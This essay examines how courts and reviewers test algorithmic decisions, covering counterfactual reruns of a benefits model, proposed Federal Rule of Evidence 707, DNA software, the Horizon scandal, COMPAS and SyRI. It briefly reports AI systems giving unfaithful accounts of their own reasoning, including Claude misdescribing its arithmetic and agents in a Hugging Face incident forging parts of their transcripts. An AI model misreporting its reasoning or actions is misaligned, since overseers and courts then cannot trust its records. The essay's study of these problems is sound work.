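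The swerving car example illustrates a test that needs no access to the inside of a model. Suppose the benefits claimant disputes the refusal, and the agency has kept the file, the model version and the original reasoning about the eight-month-old medical report. The reviewer runs the model 100 times on the unchanged file and 100 times on a copy in which only the report's date is changed, so that it is three months old. Repeated runs are needed because a single result might differ by chance. If refusals fall from 95 with the original date to 5 with the new one, the date mattered, which matches the model's stated reasoning.

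Other facts may still have mattered. The reviewer should also change the claimant's nationality, once with the old date and once with the new one, in case nationality counts only in borderline claims. An expert would run the same test on a credit-scoring model. The stated reasons suggest which facts to change first, but the reviewer also has to test facts that they suspect mattered but the text does not mention.

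The reviewer can also edit the reasoning. If the reviewer deletes the sentence about the report and the model still refuses the claim every time, the decision may not have depended on that sentence, although the model could still have taken the date from the file. If the reviewer changes the sentence to call the report recent and the model then approves the claim, the written reasoning affects the decision.

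With that kind of support, reasoning that the model wrote before its answer can back a finding about how it reached that answer. This evidence is strongest when the task was too complex for the model to do without writing and the reviewer has the full text, not a summary. If the text mentions an improper factor, that is a strong reason to investigate, even though the model may have mentioned the factor without relying on it. If the text doesn't mention such a factor, that is very little evidence that the model didn't use it, as the hint tests showed.

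Reasons that a model gives on request after a decision should count only as an argument for the decision, not as evidence of how the model reached it. The reviewer can check whether the rules require a recent medical report and whether the one submitted was too old. If both are true, the argument supports the refusal regardless of who or what wrote it. An official may adopt the argument after checking it, but should not present it as the model's reason for refusing.

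A reviewer who knows that a model's reasoning is faithful still doesn't know whether its answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between faithfulness and correctness across the models and datasets it tested. A model can faithfully report that it misread the date on the medical report, and Claude gave a false account of its addition but got the sum right.

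## When may a court accept an algorithm's output as proof?

A court may accept an algorithm's output as proof if the party offering it shows that the output is genuine and, when it is used in place of an expert's opinion, that a reliable method produced it. American evidence rules do not strictly require anyone to explain how the software reached its result, because good test results can replace an explanation. Judges disagree about how much of the software the other side may inspect. English courts have gone further and presumed that computers work properly, which contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

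### Admissibility and weight

Suppose a shop manager runs camera footage through a face recognition program, which matches the thief's face to a customer. The judge first decides whether the match is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear about it. If so, the jury decides its weight, or how much it proves. The defence can still argue that the picture was blurred, and the jury may then ignore the match.

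If a judge treats every doubt about a program as a question of how much weight its output deserves, rather than whether to admit it, jurors have to assess software they cannot test. Furman (2026) recalls in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many US courts treated the reliability requirements for human experts as questions of weight, until a 2023 amendment made clear that the judge must decide whether those requirements are met. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts the Federal Rules of Evidence. Those rules govern trials but mostly do not apply at sentencing, where some judges see risk scores.

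### Genuine but unreliable

The party offering an algorithm's output must first authenticate it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate instead of a witness.

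Expert opinions have to meet a stricter test. Rule 702 requires the party to show that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested factors judges might consider, including whether anyone has tested or peer reviewed the method, its known error rate, and whether other scientists accept it. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which looks mainly at whether other scientists accept the method.

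| Rule | What the party must show | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | The item is what the party says it is | A jury could reasonably find so |
| 901(b)(9) | The process or system produces an accurate result | A jury could reasonably find so |
| 702 | The expert's method is reliable, and so is its application to this case | More likely than not, in the judge's view |

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. A forensic scientist who relies on the face recognition program has to satisfy it, but a shop manager who only "pressed the button" may not have to. A party could therefore avoid the rule's reliability test by calling a witness who knows less.

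Fabricated recordings pose a different problem for the low standard for authenticity. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fake audiovisual material led to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI produced it. Furman's committee has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) that would require a party alleging AI fabrication to first present evidence of it. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee has not proposed the rule, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. The draft covers text as well as video, so it could matter for the logs of AI agents. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents had forged parts of their own transcripts.

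### A witness that cannot be questioned

When a human expert testifies, the other side's lawyer can ask about the expert's training, assumptions and past mistakes. The hearsay rule protects this opportunity by generally barring a witness from repeating what someone else said out of court to prove that it was true. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), which concerned a drug test, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert could not pass on an absent analyst's findings to explain the expert's own opinion. However, the federal rules define a hearsay statement as one made by a person, so courts have generally held that the rule does not cover a machine's own readings. As a result, a laboratory analyst may have to testify even though the instrument's output can be admitted without testimony from anyone who knows how the instrument works.

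Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, examined this difference in *Machine Testimony* (2017). A machine's output can be false, ambiguous or based on faulty analysis, even though a machine does not forget or hold a grudge. The cause may be a designer's assumption, a programming error, a wrong input or a worn part. Roth argues that when a jury has to rely on a machine's output being true, the law should give the opponent ways to test its credibility, as it does with human witnesses. Besides cross-examination, these include access to the machine before trial, a chance to try different inputs, and disclosure of earlier outputs that contradict the one in court. With a working copy of the face recognition program, for example, the defence could add ten photographs of similar-looking people to the database and see whether the program still identifies the customer.

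### The attempt to write a rule for machines

Furman's committee began studying AI in 2023. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap in Rule 702. The new rule would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to pass the four tests of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

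On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but held it back for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and requires advance notice to the other side. It also adds a presumption that the party offering the output must provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate.

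The committee's explanatory note tells judges what to look at:

- whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
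- whether the opponent has learned enough about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose

The second item would rule out much impressive evidence. A study in which the face recognition program matched passport photographs almost perfectly is little guide to how well it identifies a blurred figure on a shop camera. Under the third, whether a jury hears the evidence depends partly on record-keeping, though the note does not define "reproduced". A language model on a busy server might not produce the same words twice, and a judge would have to decide whether a close match is enough.

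The note also covers systems that nobody can explain. It attributes the problem to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", a loose description of machine learning. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

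An expert on the shop's program could describe its training and error rate without knowing why it matched this customer's face. The draft would therefore accept a general account of the system, backed by test results, when nobody can explain the output itself. This exception could determine the outcome of most cases about large neural networks, since most vendors will have some kind of validation study. Much would then depend on how strictly judges compare the test conditions with the facts of the case.

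Oddly, under the draft, a party may need the expert only at the hearing before the judge. Once the judge admits the output, the party can present it to the jury without the expert. The note acknowledges that the inability to cross-examine remains a concern. It suggests that the opponent could bring in reports, data, experts or inconsistent earlier outputs, and that the judge could warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether evidence that passes the admissibility test can be meaningfully tested at trial without an expert to question.

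### Objections to Rule 707

Some critics thought proposed Rule 707 unnecessary. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the US Department of Justice believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the proposal dealt with speculative future needs. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* says that parties should not be able to use AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts.

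In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation applauded the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for using AI without an expert can seem to encourage parties to do so. The redraft partly answers this objection by normally requiring an expert, and the committee states in the note that it does not want parties to replace live experts with AI.

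A third group disliked the link to Rule 702. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) complained that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms, and urged the committee to write separate standards for machines. But with separate standards, the same program would face one set of rules when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports that critics also expected too many side disputes about whether the rule applied.

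Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad because it might cover a thermometer or a till receipt. The redraft borrows a 2020 statute's definition, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The lender's four-number formula would probably count because it predicts default. An accounting program that adds up a branch's takings probably would not, even if it was badly programmed.

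The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026 and heard from technical experts, but the rule has not moved forward. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It attributes the difficulty to the burden on litigators, slow rule-making and disagreement about how to define AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is drafting its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

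### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead, according to the summary of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin thinks the existing rules can handle forgeries and experts who use AI, but leave a gap when a non-expert repeats an AI system's conclusion. No rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. The hearsay rule would normally exclude this testimony if the officer had heard the claim from a stranger in a bar.

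Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Courts could still admit some of them, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions. One covers records that a business makes routinely, unless the opponent shows that their source or method is untrustworthy. A bank's daily fraud scores might qualify for this exception, but a chatbot's answer to an officer's question about a murder would not.

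Furman's committee had set hearsay aside because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with software. Bellin's proposal avoids this problem because a court can exclude an output without questioning the software. The exceptions to the hearsay rule are a harder problem. Several rest on ideas about when people tell the truth, such as the exception for what someone blurts out in shock, and don't apply to a program. Even the exception for routine records fits imperfectly. A business depends on accurate records and has reason to correct them, but it can run a biased scoring model every day for years without noticing the bias.

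### How DNA software calculates a match

The longest-running American dispute over whether validation can replace explanation concerns DNA. A sample from a gun or a ski mask often contains cells from several people. At each tested location in the genome, a person has two genetic variants, called alleles, which appear as peaks on a chart. In a mixture, the peaks overlap, small ones can go missing, and the testing process creates some false ones. Probabilistic genotyping programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate how well different combinations of people would account for the chart.

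The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead)

Take one location in a mixture of a victim and one other person. Once the program has accounted for the victim, the remaining peaks could come from someone with alleles 12 and 14. They could also come from someone with two copies of 14, if the peak at 12 is false. From the heights of the peaks, the program gives the first possibility a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Each combination occurs in 4% of the population. If the suspect has 12 and 14:

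LR = 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.04) = 20

The data are 20 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a random person did. Programs multiply the ratios for separate locations, so ten locations like this one would give 20^10, or about 10 trillion.

Suppose another program treats false peaks as more common and reverses the weights. The ratio at one location drops to 0.2 / 0.04 = 5, and the total for ten locations is about 10 million. Either total would seem damning to a jury, but the first program's is a million times larger only because the two programs make different assumptions about false peaks.

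### What validation can and cannot show about DNA software

To validate such a program, laboratories mix DNA from known people and check that the program gives the real contributors ratios above 1 and everyone else ratios below 1. Both versions of the example would do equally well on this test, because they favour the same people. The size of the ratio is harder to check, since no chemical measurement gives the true value. If the ratios are correct, at most one non-contributor in a million should get a ratio of a million or more by chance. A laboratory can partly test the ratios by looking for violations of this limit in a large database, but no database is large enough to check a ratio of 10 trillion this way.

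In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised the White House, reviewed the published studies of programs that interpret DNA mixtures. It found adequate support for some programs, but only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Developers had done many of the studies themselves, and the council called for independent ones. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation was. Laboratories had done many more tests than they had published in usable detail.

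A 2016 New York murder prosecution that Roth discusses shows why local validation matters. TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from under the victim's fingernails was inconclusive, while STRmix linked the DNA to the defendant, Oral Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that processed the sample had not validated the program for its own procedures. The court therefore did not need to decide which program's assumptions were better, and Hillary was acquitted.

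### The source code in *State v. Pickett*

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court considered whether a defendant may inspect the source code of a program used to produce evidence against him. Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting and relied on analysis by the program TrueAllele of DNA from a gun and a ski mask. The defence asked for the code. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, called the code a trade secret and offered only a restricted inspection. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, argued that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable, and that reading its roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

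The court ordered disclosure of records including design and testing documents, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order to guard the company's secrets. The judges reasoned that a sound scientific method is not enough, because programmers can make mistakes when they turn it into code. A defendant must show a particular need for access, and Pickett's lawyers did so with expert evidence on why independent review mattered and examples of other programs in which reviewers had found faults.

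One of those examples was the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's laboratory had developed and validated. After a federal judge gave the defence access to its code, an expert found an undisclosed function that dropped some DNA data from the calculation in certain circumstances. The laboratory maintained that the change was deliberate and harmless. Either way, its published description did not match the program that produced the evidence, and nobody outside the laboratory could have learned this from an error rate.

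Perlin's argument still has some merit, because a program with clean code can use a poor model of false peaks. Inspecting the code can reveal that the program does not follow the method its makers describe, while testing can reveal that the method itself does not work well. Bug reports and change logs help with both, because they show which version a laboratory tested and what the developer changed later.

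In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele although the defence never received the source code. The court found that the relevant scientists generally accepted the program. It also rejected the argument that the code itself was a witness whom the defendant had a right to confront, noting that Perlin, the program's developer, had testified and been cross-examined. Perlin could explain the design, but a developer's testimony is not a substitute for letting the defence test the program.

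### Garrett and Rudin's case for glass boxes

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this dispute by using interpretable "glass box" models instead of black boxes. In *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023), they argue that courts wrongly assume they must choose between accuracy and understanding, because glass box models can match or exceed the accuracy of black boxes in criminal justice. They add that these models let people spot errors, such as a mistyped criminal record. Garrett and Rudin want the government to bear the burden of justifying any black box it uses against a defendant.

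This argument is most persuasive for tools that predict reoffending from a short list of facts, where simple models have performed as well as complicated ones. It is weaker for face recognition, because no formula that a juror could read comes close to a neural network's accuracy on images. DNA software falls in between. Its developers write down the biological and statistical assumptions, so an expert can in principle follow the calculation. When it is a black box, the main reason is secrecy. One such program, EuroForMix, has public source code, so a prosecutor who insists on a secret program should have to explain why an open one would not do.

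### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the worst failure involved ordinary accounting software. Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with Horizon, which recorded transactions at local branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, had to make good any shortfall that Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

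Until 2000, a party that relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of wrong data, and that people who relied on someone else's computer could not easily vouch for it. After Parliament repealed the requirement, courts applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

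The presumption did not formally stop a defendant from challenging a computer, but it required some evidence of a fault first, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was charged with stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more information about Horizon's faults and did not get what they needed. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. In 2010 a jury found Misra guilty, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

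A civil claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters exposed the faults. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, that early versions were not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems it knew about, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss. Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

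Reproducing the output would not have helped the defendants, because if a bug had entered a payment twice, anyone adding up the ledger would have got the same false shortfall. To challenge the shortfall, the defendants needed the history behind the entries, including known errors, remote changes, and complaints from other branches. The prosecution had neither validated the system properly nor explained how the shortfall arose, and the presumption let it proceed without doing either.

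American rules give a defendant a better starting point, because Rule 901(b)(9) requires the party offering a system's output to show that the system produces an accurate result. But little proof is required, and testimony from a confident employee of the software company might be enough, as the Fujitsu engineer's was for the jury in Misra's case. The draft Rule 707 would probably not have applied to Horizon, which recorded and added up transactions without predicting or recommending anything.

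### The call for evidence

In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the use of software-generated evidence in criminal proceedings in England and Wales. The ministry asked how the presumption that computers operate correctly worked in practice, whether the law should change, and which kinds of evidence a new rule should cover. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the presumption.

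Defining the scope is difficult because almost every prosecution now includes digital material. If prosecutors had to prove that every telephone and breath-test device worked, routine trials would take far longer, so the ministry suggested leaving out material such as ordinary text messages. But the line between recording and calculating is unclear. Horizon looked like a simple record of what sub-postmasters had typed in, but its errors came from the software that stored, transmitted and corrected those entries.

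Restoring the old requirement would not have been enough to protect the sub-postmasters, because a party could often have met it by stating that the computer was working properly. In 2021, Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of them, and several computer scientists made a more practical proposal. A party relying on a computer system would first have to disclose the system's known errors, reports of past failures, security audit results, and the record of software changes. If these raised doubts, the party would then have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence in the case.

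## What happens when people challenge an algorithmic decision in court?

People have won court challenges to algorithmic decisions without learning how the system worked. Some won because nobody could check the calculation, and others because an agency had not explained a cut or tested its formula. A challenge can still fail if the court finds enough other reasons for the decision.

The American cases against public bodies rest mainly on due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. A customer cannot use this rule to challenge a private lender's refusal.

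### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved in standardized tests compared with the state average. It then divided this score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

index = score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five ratings. Dividing a score of −3.98 by a standard error of 2.00 gives an index of −1.99, which avoids that rating, while a score of −4.02 with the same standard error gives −2.01 and falls into it. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

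In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers had received a general description of the scoring method, a list of their pupils, and the share of each pupil's teaching that the district credited to them. They did not get the equations, the code or the other pupils' results. The district didn't have the code either, and it never checked the scores that SAS sent. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with far more access than a teacher had. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, and that a rerun might change their colleagues' ratings.

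The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. An appeal court had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for the controllers' own test. The Texas court applied the same reasoning to the teachers' scores. It considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly under its own method, with the right data and working software. The teachers were therefore entitled to a way to reproduce or otherwise verify the result. SAS's trade secrets did not help the district, because the court could overturn the policy without requiring SAS to disclose them.

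The teachers lost their argument that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching. They said its results were unstable and, according to Education Week (2017), that it put teachers of English-language learners and high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores. The court replied that the Constitution requires only a rational link between the measure and a legitimate goal, and allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The teachers had a much stronger right to check how their scores were calculated than to have the scores based on a good formula.

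The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the district settled five months later. In *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, Ravitch (2017) reprinted the union's announcement that the district had agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge.

### The risk score in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report in which COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision.

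Loomis saw his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his history, including 12 earlier arrests, but not how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its maker, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. The two sides could not agree on how the program used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his due process claim. It reasoned that he could check the answers and present other information to show that the scores were wrong. But it also limited what judges may do with such scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Each report must also warn the judge that:

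- the maker has not disclosed how the program weighs factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies question whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

The court thus asked for a justification of the sentence that did not depend on the score. The sentencing judge had said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Nobody can test that statement, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show how easily people can be wrong about what influenced them. The warnings also have a practical weakness, because a judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong but not whether it is too high or too low for this defendant.

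Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had breached its legal duty to use accurate information because it had applied risk assessment tools to Indigenous prisoners without checking that the tools worked for them.

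### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities and uses a formula to limit how much each person may spend in a year. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other needs. This formula is as easy to follow as the lender's. But when the state made deep cuts, it called the reasons trade secrets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the claimants. Their *Class Action Complaint* put the cuts at up to 42%.

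The state's letters gave people their new budget and attached the assessor's form and the calculation, but did not explain why the budget was lower than the year before. According to Willamette Law Online's summary of the appeal ruling, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a notice must contain the reasons for the action. To contest a cut, a family needs to know what changed, for instance that an assessor now thinks their son can dress himself, and what the assessor based that on.

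In 2016 the case returned to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, which examined how the state had built the formula (*K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*). Officials had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733, mostly because the others contained errors or gaps. They estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but had never checked the actual number. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reviewed.

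The court held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. It ordered the state to draw up a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. It also ruled on access to the 20-page booklet in which assessors scored abilities such as eating and dressing. Assessors copied and added up the scores by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Families could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it in an appeal, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. The court ordered the state to let families use the pages they needed, and suggested a protective order to protect the publisher's interests.

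Many participants could not have used any of this information alone. The judge therefore required the state to find a competent person to help each of them before it confirmed a cut. In a partial settlement, the state also agreed to let the public inspect and copy its budget-setting methods.

The Idaho court examined the quality of the formula much more closely than the Texas court had, partly because it applied a different legal test. It had to weigh the risk of a wrong decision directly, whereas the Houston teachers' challenge to EVAAS had to meet the much more demanding test of irrationality. The evidence also differed. The Idaho claimants could show where the formula went wrong because they had obtained it and questioned the officials who built it, while the Houston teachers could show only that they had no way to check EVAAS.

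### French and Dutch rulings

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed public authorities to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). The Council reviewed the law before it took effect, not in response to one person's complaint, and upheld it because of its safeguards. An authority has to tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Someone who appeals to the authority must get a new decision that isn't based solely on the algorithm.

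The Council also required the authority to understand its system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had handled their case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A model that developers train once and then leave unchanged does not revise its own rules, so this restriction does not prohibit machine learning. A large neural network could still fail the requirement to explain in detail. The EU's Court of Justice, in its 2025 ruling on the ten-euro phone contract, saw a tension between detail and intelligibility that the French decision does not address.

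In the Netherlands, a program called AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on nature reserves. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, considered livestock farm permits that relied on these calculations. It held that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions in the program fully, in good time and without being asked. Otherwise the program would be a black box to anyone who wanted to contest a permit, and the two sides would not be on an equal footing.

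Two years later the same court ruled that the government could not issue permits under the wider nitrogen programme, because the programme allowed new pollution based on conservation benefits that were still uncertain. Even full disclosure of the AERIUS calculations could not have fixed this, since the flaw was in the legal plan rather than the calculations.

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from tax, benefits and other agencies to flag people who might be committing fraud. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. It also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the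 system was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The state had said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this.

| Case | What people received | What they lacked | What the court asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (2016) | Scores and 21 answers | The weights and a Wisconsin validation study | Justification of the sentence on independent grounds |
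| *K.W.* (2016) | A budget calculation | Reasons for the cut and usable copies of the scoring booklet | Explanation of the change, and regular testing of the formula |
| Houston (2017) | An outline of the method and a list of pupils | Equations, code and other pupils' results | A way to reproduce or verify the score |
| AERIUS (2017) | The results of the calculations | Some of the choices, data and assumptions behind them | Explanation, before anyone has to ask for it |
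| 2018-765 DC (2018) | No individual case | No individual case | A detailed and intelligible explanation |
| SyRI (2020) | Often nothing | The risk model and its indicators | Enough transparency to justify the intrusion |

### Claims against companies

People who sue private companies need a legal basis other than due process. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of a class action against the health insurer UnitedHealth to proceed. Patients and their families allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care too early. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. The judge let the contract claims continue because a court could decide whether the insurer had kept this promise without ruling on anyone's medical needs. If the program replaced the doctors, the insurer could lose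 these claims even if the refusals were medically sound.

In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other job applicants aged 40 and over. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no human had read the application. The judge ruled that a court could decide for all the applicants together whether Workday's recommendation system puts older people at a disadvantage, but did not find that Workday had discriminated.

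### A survey of 168 cases

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 to find out what successful challenges have in common. The cases came from legal databases, enforcement records, journalism and campaign groups, and covered fields such as employment, housing, credit, benefits and criminal justice. Stewart counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 120 cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had access to evidence about the system (93%), and in one of the 11 where they had none (9%).

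The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether claimants succeeded. Among claimants with access to evidence, 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and continue to a ruling. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Claimants who obtain documents and find nothing wrong may give up, so their cases never count as losses. The figures therefore don't show how much access to documents would improve a particular person's chances.

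Six of the eight losses with access were claims against online platforms such as Facebook and Google. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and infers that evidence is useless where the law protects the defendant. That is logically true, but these cases are poor evidence for it. Courts decided all six on the pleadings, before the claimants could demand internal documents, so it is hard to see how the claimants had "full" access. In one of the cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court relied on the limits of an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230.

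The coding has other problems. One researcher did all of it and checked it only by recoding 50 cases two weeks later. The survey lists *People v. Wakefield* as a success with full access, although the defence lost and never received the source code. It also codes SyRI as full access, although the claimants won largely because the state had withheld the model. Three of the losses without access were claims by Uber and Lyft drivers that failed because they had to go to private arbitration. The survey's tables are also inconsistent, giving both 10 and 12 as the number of losses without access.

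Small corrections can change a success rate substantially when the group has only 11 cases. The survey does not include Houston, where teachers based their successful claim on their lack of access. Counting Houston and SyRI as wins without access would raise the success rate in that group from 9% to 23% (3 of 13). The survey is therefore more useful for cataloguing the obstacles people meet than for measuring their effects.

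### A right to run the test oneself

Stewart also describes how the proposed right to query a system with altered inputs would work. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access and could then make up to 50 queries. The organisation would have to run these queries on the version of the model that made the decision and return each score with its percentile rank and a margin of uncertainty.

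In Stewart's example, a hiring program rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which would have been enough. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises it only to 0.58, but this could still give her grounds for appeal if it moved her up by more than 15 percentile points. The employer would then have to justify the difference. If it had not kept the old model, the presumption would favour Maria.

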